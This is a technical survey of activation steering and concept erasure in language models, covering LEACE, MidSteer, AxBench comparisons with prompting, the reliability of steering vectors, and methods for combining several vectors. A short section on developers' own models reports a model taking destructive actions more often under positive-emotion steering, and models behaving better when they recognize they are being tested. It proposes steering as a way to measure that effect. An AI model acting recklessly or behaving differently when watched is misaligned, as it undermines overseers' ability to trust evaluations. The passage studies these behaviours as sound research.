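With β = 1, this is the mean projection from the section on linear erasure. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that it equals LEACE when the activations are standardized (mean zero and whitened). With β = 2, the edit reflects the activation, so a component of +2 along u becomes −2. This reverses the sign of Cov(x, z), and for standardized activations it is again the smallest affine edit that does so. For other activations, the smallest such edit subtracts twice what LEACE does, which Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch.

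In the running example, where Cov(x, z) = (1, 0) and Cov(x, y) = (0.6, 0.8), reflection sends the activation (2, 1) to (−2, 1). It also reduces the covariance between the correlated concept y and its fixed readout by twice as much as erasure does, from 1 to 0.28, compared with 0.64 after erasure.

Reflection swaps the two groups' averages only if the groups are equally large. Suppose the activations are centred and a tenth of the inputs have the concept. If v is the difference between the two averages, the average with the concept is 0.9v and the average without it is −0.1v. Reflection sends these to −0.9v and 0.1v. The difference changes sign, but the average for inputs that had the concept is now nine times as far from the centre as the original average for inputs without it.

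Marshall and colleagues raise a related objection to projection without centring. Projection sets the component along v to zero, but inputs without the concept may have a nonzero component. In the four-point example, the average without the concept, (1, 1), has a component of 0.4v, and the average with it, (4, 2), has a component of 1.4v. Projection to zero therefore leaves every activation with less of the concept than the average activation without it.

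Their alternative, affine concept editing, first resets the component to a reference value and then adds a chosen amount. If P is the orthogonal projection onto v and m₀ is the average activation without the concept, the edit is

f(x) = x − Px + Pm₀ + αv.

Setting α = 0 gives every activation the average level found without the concept, and setting α = 1 gives every activation the average level found with the concept. In the example, (1, 0) starts with a component of 0.3v and (5, 2) with a component of 1.7v. Setting α = 1 changes both components to 1.4v, which moves the activations to (4.3, 1.1) and (4.1, 1.7). Adding v instead would change the components to 1.3v and 2.7v.

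Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten open models and found that its results depended less on the prompt than those of plain addition. In a recurrent network, projecting to zero produced nonsense, while resetting to the reference value produced coherent text. In preliminary experiments, LEACE did not improve control and often made it worse, although it changes the activations less.

A concept can also be a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues studied how strongly a verb favours "sent Ann a letter" over "sent a letter to Ann". They took steering vectors from example sentences, reduced each to 50 coordinates and fitted a regression that predicts the verb's preference. If the regression has weights w, the smallest change that brings its prediction to a target value is

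(target − prediction) w / ‖w‖².

With w = (3, 4), for example, raising the prediction by 5 requires adding (0.6, 0.8).

Vectors from these sentences made Llama-2-13B more likely to repeat the sentences' construction, and the size of the effect varied with the verb's preference. This relationship reversed when Zhou and colleagues replaced each preference with its opposite, and it almost disappeared when they gave all the verbs the same extreme preference. The direction found by the regression therefore influences the model's output, and the edit could set a chosen value along it.

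### One-way switching with MidSteer

Reflection is a poor way to replace horses with motorcycles because it also tends to turn motorcycles into horses, and it treats everything in the data as one or the other. MidSteer, also from Gaintseva and colleagues, makes the replacement in only one direction.

Let c = Cov(x, z) for the concept to replace and g = Cov(x, y) for its replacement. Switching requires the edited activations to vary with z as the original ones varied with y:

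Cov(f(x), z) = g.

Suppose the edit adds Qx to a centred activation. The condition becomes Qc = g − c, and we again want the smallest expected squared change. As in the derivation of LEACE, each coordinate should receive a multiple of the least-squares prediction of z. Scaling the prediction correctly gives

f(x) = x + (g − c)(cᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The edit subtracts the measured amount of the old concept along its direction, c, and adds the same amount along the new concept's direction, g. It reduces to LEACE when g is zero and to the reflection when g is −c.

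In the running example, the matrix is

[[0.6, 0], [0.8, 1]].

The edit sends z's direction, (1, 0), to y's, (0.6, 0.8). It also moves y's direction to (0.36, 1.28), because an input with y has a component along z, and the edit converts that component too. The covariance between y and its readout rises from 1 to 1.24. If the two directions were perpendicular after whitening, the edit would leave y's direction unchanged.

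We could prevent this side effect by requiring y's direction to stay fixed, as in SPLINCE. We would then measure z with the SPLINCE score, x₁ − 0.75x₂, which has zero covariance with y. The edit's matrix would be [[0.6, 0.3], [0.8, 0.4]], which sends both z's direction and y's direction to (0.6, 0.8). The expected squared change would rise from 0.8 to 1.25.

Without that extra condition, replacing a concept with a similar one takes only a small edit. If the two covariance vectors have equal length and an angle θ between them after whitening, the change in whitened coordinates is proportional to 2 − 2 cos θ. This change shrinks as θ decreases, whereas SPLINCE's edit grows.

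How common the concepts are in the data also affects the result, because each covariance includes the concept's frequency as a factor. If horses and motorcycles are equally common, MidSteer moves the average horse exactly onto the average motorcycle. If motorcycles are twice as common, it moves the average horse to a point twice as far from the overall average as the average motorcycle is.

### Tests of MidSteer

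Gaintseva and colleagues changed horses to motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, using 80 prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The table shows how well the images match the word "motorcycle" and how much the edit distorts them, measured by comparing images made with and without it. The plain edit is the reflection with β = 2.

| Prompt and measure | No edit | Plain reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
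|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse: motorcycle score | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Motorcycle: motorcycle score | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| Motorcycle: distortion | – | 212.4 | 207.6 | 12.7 |
| Cow: distortion | – | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| Legislator: distortion | – | 24.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles. Both reflections also turned motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer left them almost unchanged. This suggests that the two concepts are nearly perpendicular in SDXL after whitening. Whitening helped with cows, which resemble horses, but not with legislators, where the plain edit caused the least distortion. Dogs and cats should be a harder pair because they have more in common. Gaintseva and colleagues report similar patterns for that pair and for chihuahuas and muffins.

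Another experiment tested switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, using prompts that tend to produce toxic text. MidSteer multiplies the amount it adds by a strength β, where β = 1 is a complete switch. At β = 5, it reduced average toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281. LEACE-Switch reduced it to 0.346, and the plain edit raised it slightly to 0.380. The plain edit also reduced the score for four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while the other two edits left that score unchanged or slightly higher.

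Helpfulness was 0.117 both before and after MidSteer. By these measures, the edit suppressed toxicity without adding helpfulness, so it did not really switch one concept for the other. This may be partly because the strength was high. At β = 5, the covariance with toxicity becomes 5g − 4c, which is far past the target and includes a strong push away from the original concept.

In SDXL, switching violence to peace at the same strength reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0. Gaintseva and colleagues write that MidSteer had the highest peace score, but in their results it scored 94.0 and the plain edit scored 96.5. The plain edit also distorted the images less.

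### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest way to make a model write about a concept is to ask it to. AxBench compared this kind of prompting with activation steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

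The table shows averages over two layers in each model. It also shows how well each method detects the concept in text, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
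| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every steering method. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning, learns an edit to a few dimensions of the activations. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns one vector for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. During training, it adds the vector to the activations in proportion to how strongly the vector detects the concept in the text, and adjusts the vector to make text with the concept more probable.

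The probe detected concepts as well as the mean-difference vector did, but its steering score was less than half the vector's. This fits the distinction in the first section between the direction that best predicts a concept and the direction along which the activations differ. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering.

Bhalla and colleagues independently reached a similar result, using 210 open-ended prompts and four small models. Edits worked for some features and models but not others. They often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better. The best editing method for simple topics was the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation to get a score for every token. To steer the model, they raised one token's score and converted the scores back into an activation.

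AxBench favours prompting in some ways. Most of its concepts are topics or kinds of wording, which are easy to ask for. The concepts all come from lists of SAE features, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that they are often too fine-grained and aren't organized by subject or level of detail. But prompting may have an even larger lead on today's much stronger models, since its score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the mean-difference vector scored about 0.24 on both.

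Newer work has narrowed the gap. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) outperformed every activation edit it was compared with on four benchmarks and three models. On AxBench, it scored 0.28 to 0.32 points higher than the best competing edit and 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the mean-difference vector, but lower than prompting. It beat prompting on all three models in tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, which are harder to put into an instruction than a topic is.

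Much of the improvement on AxBench came from tuning the method for each concept. Using one configuration for every concept lowered its scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points, though it still beat all the other edits in 10 of the 12 settings across the four benchmarks. A person who needs to steer hundreds of concepts may not have time to tune each one.

The low scores of SAEs are also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It tests features on instructions from the same source as AxBench's, with 20 possible strengths for each. It also treats steering as a test of the label: if adding a feature produces the concept in its label, the label is probably right. Wu and colleagues had already attributed the low scores partly to bad labels.

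*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs activation edits that mimic the effect of a prompt. It also tests steering combined with prompting, which is closer to how a developer might use steering in practice.

None of these scores measures interference directly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. A vector for cheerfulness could therefore make a model less truthful and still get a perfect score.

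### Reliability across inputs

Average scores can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured, on 36 data sets, how far each vector shifted the model's preference toward answers with the target behaviour over answers without it. The average shift was in the right direction for every type of prompt, but the preference shifted the wrong way on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the data set.

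Each example gives a difference between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the differences pointed in more similar directions, the vectors had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Suppose two thirds of the examples differ by (2, 0) and one third by (−1, 0). The average is (1, 0), and adding it makes the last third behave less like the target.

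This agreement is a useful test because it can be checked before anyone steers the model. If it is low, a higher strength will not help, because inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction will only move further that way. The later study *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that the underlying problem may be a mismatch between the kind of edit and the model's representation, as when a single direction does not describe a concept well. A long-term aim of the study is to predict whether a behaviour is steerable using only a description of it.

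Another approach is to let the edit depend on the input. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects individual activation units and changes each in proportion to its current value. On Gemma-2-9B, its average accuracy on commonsense and mathematics questions was 83.96%. Accuracy fell to 83.04% with the same strength for every unit, to 82.05% with a fixed mean-difference vector, and to 79.08% with randomly chosen units. On these tasks, the choice of units mattered more than adapting the edit to each input.

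Unreliable vectors are a problem for composition too. If two vectors each work on 80% of inputs and fail independently, both will work on only 64% of them, even if the vectors do not interfere with each other.

### Steering in developers' own models

Anthropic briefly planned to use steering in a released product, Claude Fable 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the first version of the model's system card (the developer's published report on its capabilities and safety), from June 2026. The card listed steering vectors among several safeguards that would make the model less useful for developing frontier AI models. Users would not have known when these safeguards were active. After strong criticism, Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours.

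Developers can also use steering in tests before release to check whether an internal state affects what a model does. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that adding vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for negative emotions and for rigour had the opposite effect.

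If the same interference occurs in other models, a developer who steers one to sound more cheerful might also make it more reckless. A check of fluency or helpfulness could easily miss the change.

Steering could also help with a problem in more recent tests. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate in the system card of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

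We could get that estimate by repeating the tests while steering the awareness down, but not by reading the awareness from the activations. We would also need to compare the results with those from steering with a random vector of the same length. Without that control, we could not tell whether a change in behaviour came from the lower awareness or from the disturbance that any large vector causes.

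## Applying several steering vectors at once

A developer who wants short answers in German can make one steering vector for brevity and another for German, then apply both. The simplest way is to add them all at one layer:

f(x) = x + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

The alternative is to add each vector at the layer where it works best. If xₗ is the activation at layer l, and lᵢ is the layer chosen for vector i, the edits are

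f(xₗ) = xₗ + αᵢvᵢ at l = lᵢ, for each i from 1 to n.

Steering vectors can still interact when we add them at different layers. If we add v₁ at one layer and v₂ at a later one, v₁ is usually still in the residual stream when we add v₂, because layers only add to the stream. v₁ also changes the outputs of the layers in between, so we add v₂ to activations that differ from the ones we used to compute it.

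### How overlap changes the strengths

Let u₁ and u₂ be two steering vectors scaled to length one, with cosine ρ. Adding α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ to an activation changes its component along u₁ by α₁ + ρα₂ and its component along u₂ by α₂ + ρα₁. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured cosines in Llama-3.2-3B of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, adding the concise and expert vectors together changes the component along each by only 0.55, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors together changes the component along each by 1.46.

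We can correct for this by choosing different strengths. To move the two components by s₁ and s₂, we need

α₁ = (s₁ − ρs₂) / (1 − ρ²) and α₂ = (s₂ − ρs₁) / (1 − ρ²).

Moving the activation by 1 along both vectors in a pair requires a strength of 1.82 on each vector for the concise and expert tones, and 0.68 on each for the casual and empathetic tones. The concise and expert vectors partly oppose each other, so their combined edit has length 1.91, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular pair. Larger edits are more likely to make the text incoherent. Finding the strengths for n vectors requires solving n equations, and adding another vector can change every strength.

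A common shortcut is to orthogonalize the vectors by subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁. Adding the second vector then no longer changes the component along u₁, but adding the first still changes the component along u₂. With both strengths at 1, the component along u₁ moves by exactly 1 and the component along u₂ moves by 1 + ρ − ρ². For the concise and expert tones, the component along u₂ moves by only 0.35, even less than without the correction.

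Two vectors can also affect each other's concepts even when their cosine is zero. In the first section's example, where the coordinates had variances 9 and 1, the mean-difference vector was (3, 1) and the probe weights pointed along (1/3, 1). Adding (3, 1) raises the probe's score by 2, but adding the perpendicular vector (−1, 3) raises it by 2.67. After whitening, the two vectors are no longer perpendicular, which reveals the overlap.

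Vectors that also pass this test can still interact in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Starting from (0, 0), adding 1 to either coordinate alone doesn't change the neuron's output, but adding 1 to both raises it to 0.5.

Many transformers also rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it, so perpendicular steering vectors dilute one another more as their number grows. If an activation has length 10 and we add a perpendicular steering vector of length 10, the steered component is 0.71 times the total length. Adding a second vector of length 10, perpendicular to both, reduces that share to 0.58, and with four steering vectors in total it is 0.45.

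### Language and conciseness

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) had little success summing vectors for several behaviours into one. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) report in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* that applying the vectors separately in the same run worked better. They also try to limit incoherence by keeping only the part of each vector that lies along directions in which ordinary activations vary. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) applied vectors at separate layers and got a model to follow two constraints at once, but this was a side experiment on one model with few prompts.

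Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that badly chosen layers and strengths explained the failures. They made a mean-difference vector for each of nine languages by contrasting that language with English, and a conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "be concise". They scaled every vector to length one, then tried four layers and five strengths in each of four models. The table shows the settings they chose. The Qwen strengths are larger because vectors from the two model families differ greatly in scale.

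| Model | Language: layer | Language: strength | Conciseness: layer | Conciseness: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

Language steering worked best in early layers and conciseness steering near the middle. At the latest layer tested, language steering scored close to zero at every strength. Three of the eight strengths in the table are the highest that Kang and colleagues tried (8 for Llama and 80 for Qwen), so higher strengths might have worked better in those cases.

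They scored each pair of vectors by the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length compared with an unsteered answer, and a language model's rating of relevance and coherence. As in AxBench, a low score on any one measure sharply lowers the overall score. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The length measure is flawed because an answer half as long as the original scores only 0.5, even if that is the ideal length.

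Steering language and conciseness together generally scored below asking for both in the prompt, and results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. But steering beat prompting in all four models when Kang and colleagues combined language with a safety-related attribute, with or without conciseness.

### Does a small cosine predict success?

Joshi and colleagues asked whether geometry could predict when edits fail to combine. Kang and colleagues conjecture that it can, and that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The cosines between their vectors for different attributes were close to zero at every depth, except that the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. This overlap was larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

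The evidence for this conjecture is thin. Kang and colleagues had only three attributes and steered two of the three possible pairs. Steering beat prompting for one pair but not the other. This comparison is an imperfect measure of how well two vectors combine, because it also depends on how well prompting works for that pair. In addition, the overlap between language and conciseness appeared in late layers, but they applied the vectors at early and middle layers.

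Across languages, combining vectors tended to do the most harm where the vectors' cosines were further from zero, but there were exceptions, and Kang and colleagues call this support preliminary. We would also expect near-zero cosines by chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so almost any two unrelated concepts would pass a test for near-zero cosine.

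In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied many more attributes. They made vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhetorical questions, a formal tone and rhyme, and compared several ways of applying two at once. The table gives average trait expression and coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: expression | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: expression | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
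|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized sum | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

With every method, including making the vectors perpendicular, the model expressed the traits 16 to 40 points less strongly than when steered on one trait at a time. Only the averages of unit vectors reached the coherence score of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues considered acceptable.

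However, this is an imperfect test of Kang and colleagues' method. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each trait at only two layers, 16 and 20, so their "separate" layers were at most four apart, while Kang and colleagues' were 8 to 20 apart. When two traits had different best layers, the orthogonalized sum and the average of tuned vectors became the same as the separate-layer method. Much of the incoherence may also come from adding two vectors, each at nearly its full strength.

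Averaging steering vectors weakens the edit for each trait. The average of n perpendicular unit vectors, multiplied by α, moves each trait's component by α/n, and the total edit has length α/√n. With four vectors, each trait gets a quarter of the strength and the total edit is half as long as with one. This fits the results of Subbiah and colleagues, who combined up to four traits in emails and summaries. With averaged unit vectors, the text became more coherent as they added traits, but the traits became weaker. With four traits, most methods scored around zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2 for how well the text matched the requested traits.

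### Concepts that rarely occur together

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that angle is only one part of interference. For two features of a sparse autoencoder, with decoder vectors dᵢ and dⱼ and values aᵢ and aⱼ, they define effective interference as

(dᵢ·dⱼ) × E[aᵢaⱼ].

The second factor is the share of inputs on which both features are active, multiplied by the average product of their values on those inputs. If two features have a cosine of 0.5 and are active together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, their effective interference is 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. Two features with the same average product and a cosine of 0.1, but active together on half of all inputs, have an effective interference of 0.2, ten times as much.

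In autoencoders trained on the language model Pythia-160M, the total overlap between features rose during training, while effective interference peaked early and then fell. Training apparently separated the features that were often active together and left other overlaps in place.

Costa and Tolooshams did not test steering, and they caution that their measure describes how features combine in a reconstruction, not how a model behaves. But the idea matters for steering because applying two vectors at every token makes the concepts always occur together. For the pair with a cosine of 0.5, effective interference would rise from 0.02 to 2 if their values stayed the same. An overlap that is harmless in ordinary text could become a problem when we steer towards an unusual combination, such as a legal contract in the style of a nursery rhyme.

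### One edit for several concepts

Some methods compute a single edit from all the target concepts. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small neural network to predict several attributes from an activation. Their method, K-Steering, then changes the activation in the direction that most raises the network's scores for the wanted attributes and lowers its scores for unwanted ones:

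f(x) = x − α∇L(x),

where L is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus that of the wanted ones. The direction depends on the activation, so it can reflect nonlinear interactions between attributes. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would add a fixed combination of probe weights, which AxBench found to be poor steering vectors.

The main test measured how much steering raised the average probability that a separate classifier gave to the target attributes. For conversational tones in OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 with one target, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three. Averaged mean-difference vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. Part of the decline comes from the measure. The classifier's probabilities sum to one, so three targets can average at most one third. With two tones in Mistral 7B, averaged vectors scored 0.12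 and K-Steering 0.09, although Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering beat averaged vectors in every setting.

The scoring classifier had the same design as the one used for steering, which may favour K-Steering. As a check, a language model judged the responses in 15 cases where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed greatly, and it preferred the same method as the classifier in only 10.

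ORBIT, from Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates the activation instead of adding to it. For each trait, it takes the plane that contains the mean-difference vector u and the main remaining direction in which examples with and without the trait differ. It merges these planes into a shared subspace, then splits each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The outside part stays the same. The inside part keeps its length but turns to point along

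Σ gₖuₖ, with gₖ = max(0, −x·uₖ).

The weight gₖ is zero if the activation already points towards trait k, and grows as the activation points further away. For example, if an activation has components of −3 and −4 along two perpendicular traits, the rotation changes them to 3 and 4. An optional boost adds a shift where the inside part is too weak for a rotation to have much effect.

Traits can share a subspace without being perpendicular to each other. Suppose two traits have a cosine of −0.45, and an activation in the plane they span has components of −1 and −3 along them. The target direction leans so far towards the second trait that steering raises the first component only to about −0.5, which is still on the wrong side of zero.

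Ghasemi and colleagues compared the methods on five conversational tones and five personality traits. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each response expressed its targets. The table shows the average ratings for steering toward three targets at once.

| Model | Targets | No edit | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
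| Qwen2.5-7B | Tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

ORBIT did much better than summed vectors on personality traits. For tones, summed vectors scored slightly higher in two of the three models, but they strengthened some tones while weakening others. With three tones, ORBIT scored above zero in all three models on a measure that is positive only if every target improves, while summed vectors scored below zero in all three. ORBIT was still far from reliable, improving only 57% of the targeted traits when given two personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. It also edits every layer, whereas summed vectors are usually added at only a few, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of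 rotation.

### Choosing where and when each vector acts

Two vectors interfere less if they rarely act on the same token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which gives each vector θₜ a learned gate:

f(x) = x + Σ Gₜ(x)θₜ, with Gₜ(x) = σ(wₜ·x + bₜ).

Here σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. The method then rescales the result to the activation's original length. Training moves activations from undesirable answers towards the distribution of activations from desirable answers. It also penalizes opening a gate on activations that are already desirable, opening many gates at once, and overlap between the vectors.

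MAT-Steer used vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The best results from any other method, including fine-tuning, were 58.6%, 55.9% and 58.1%.

Removing the penalty on overlap, which encourages the vectors to be perpendicular, lowered accuracy on truthfulness from 61.9% to 59.7%. Removing instead the penalty for steering activations that were already desirable lowered it to 57.4%, so avoiding unnecessary steering mattered more than keeping the vectors perpendicular.

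Oozeer and colleagues object that data sets like these combine separate yes/no tests, so no single response has to show several attributes at once. Nguyen and colleagues also rated open-ended responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence, and MAT-Steer beat the strongest competing steering method in 55.8% of comparisons. But they decided each comparison by the average of the five ratings, which can hide a lower rating on one quality.

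The steering strength can also change as the model writes. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) steered Mistral 7B towards other languages, safer or less safe answers, and formal or informal ones. When only the first token was steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at a constant strength worked better, but a high strength produced nonsense. Reducing the strength steadily over the response kept most of the effect and made the text more fluent.

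The best strength and schedule differed between properties. Scalena and colleagues therefore set each vector's strength at every step according to how much the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities. For example, once a response has started in Italian, the model tends to continue in Italian, so the language vector can weaken and interfere less with the others. They report that this method kept all the chosen properties strong with little loss of fluency. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) also adjusts strength at each step, using the plausibility of the next token to avoid steering too hard.

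### Learning how to combine behaviours

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) edit the model's input instead of its later activations. They train one vector for each behaviour and place it after the prompt, as if it were another word. Training adjusts only the vector, not the model, until the model's predictions match those it makes when the prompt contains a written instruction for that behaviour.

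They then freeze these vectors and train one more, a composition token that goes between the vectors for two behaviours and works like the word "and". They train it on pairs of behaviours drawn from a set of 11, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. Another four behaviours, including answering in German and in title case, appear only in the tests. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's responses met every requirement.

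| Method | Pairs used in training | Pairs with a new behaviour | Triples with a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

Without the composition token, accuracy on triples with a new behaviour fell from 59.5% to 33.2%, so the model needed to learn how to combine the behaviours. Across seven models, steering tokens alone did about as well as instructions, and using both gave the best result on new pairs in six of them. The order of three behaviours affected results with tokens more than results with instructions. Some combinations are difficult with any method. Title case conflicts with German, for example, because German capitalizes every noun.

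The near-total failure of mean-difference vectors is weak evidence about composition, because even a single such vector is much worse than an instruction at enforcing exact requirements such as a word count. The vectors also produced broken text here, with an average quality rating of 1.1 out of 5.

### Adding another attribute

The methods differ in how much work it takes to add an attribute to an existing set.

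| Method | Work needed for a new attribute |
|---|---|
| Summed vectors | Compute one vector and retune the strengths |
| ORBIT | Compute one plane, rebuild the shared subspace by formula and retune any boost |
| Dynamic strengths (Scalena and colleagues) | Compute one vector for each step of generation |
| Steering tokens | Train one token and reuse the composition token |
| K-Steering | Retrain the classifier with the new label and tune a strength for each new combination |
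| MAT-Steer | Retrain all the vectors and gates together |

Ghasemi and colleagues write that steering tokens need training for every combination of attributes, but Radevski and colleagues' results on new behaviours contradict this. K-Steering is also more flexible than it appears in the table if we know the possible attributes in advance. One classifier for ten debating styles can be used to steer towards any of the 175 combinations of up to three styles, although the method has to compute a gradient at every token.

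Adding an attribute requires new tests even if the method needs no retraining, because good results on the old combinations do not guarantee that the new ones will work. A tenth attribute, for example, creates nine new pairs and 36 new triples.

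## Combining erasure with steering, and the order of the edits

Steering vectors added at the same layer give the same sum in any order, but order can matter when one of the edits is an erasure. Suppose a model writes job references, and its developer wants it to ignore the candidate's gender and sound warmer. Erasing gender and then adding a warmth vector can give different activations from adding the vector first and then erasing gender.

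### When erasure and steering commute

Let P be an eraser's matrix and αv a steering shift. Erasing first gives Px + αv, and steering first gives P(x + αv) = Px + αPv. The two results differ by α(v − Pv), so for any nonzero α the edits commute only if

Pv = v.

In other words, the eraser must leave the steering vector unchanged.

In the running example, the LEACE eraser for z is diag(0, 1), which deletes the first coordinate, and y's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens to the activation (1, 1) with α = 2.

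| Eraser for z | Erase, then steer | Steer, then erase |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, diag(0, 1) | (1.2, 2.6) | (0, 2.6) |
| SPLINCE, [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]] | (1.95, 2.6) | (1.95, 2.6) |

Steering after LEACE raises the fixed readout of y by 2.0, but steering before LEACE raises it by only 1.28, because LEACE then removes part of the shift. With SPLINCE, the increase is 2.0 in both orders. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to leave Cov(x, y) unchanged, and for a yes/no label the mean-difference vector is a multiple of Cov(x, y). SPLINCE therefore leaves that vector unchanged too, so steering along y commutes with erasing z.

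The steering vector often comes from contrasting prompts and the eraser from a labelled data set, so Pv will only approximately equal v. SPLINCE can magnify the mismatch. When the cosine between the two concepts is 0.95, it replaces the first coordinate with about three times the second, so an error of 0.1 in v's second coordinate becomes an error of about 0.3 in Pv's first coordinate.

We can also change the steering vector instead of the eraser, replacing v with Pv. The edits then always commute, because applying P to Pv leaves it unchanged. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this step to a refusal vector and an abstention vector, subtracting from each its component along the other. In the running example, Pv is (0, 0.8), and both orders give (0, 2.6). The shift is weaker, so raising the readout of y by 2.0 would take a strength of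 3.125.

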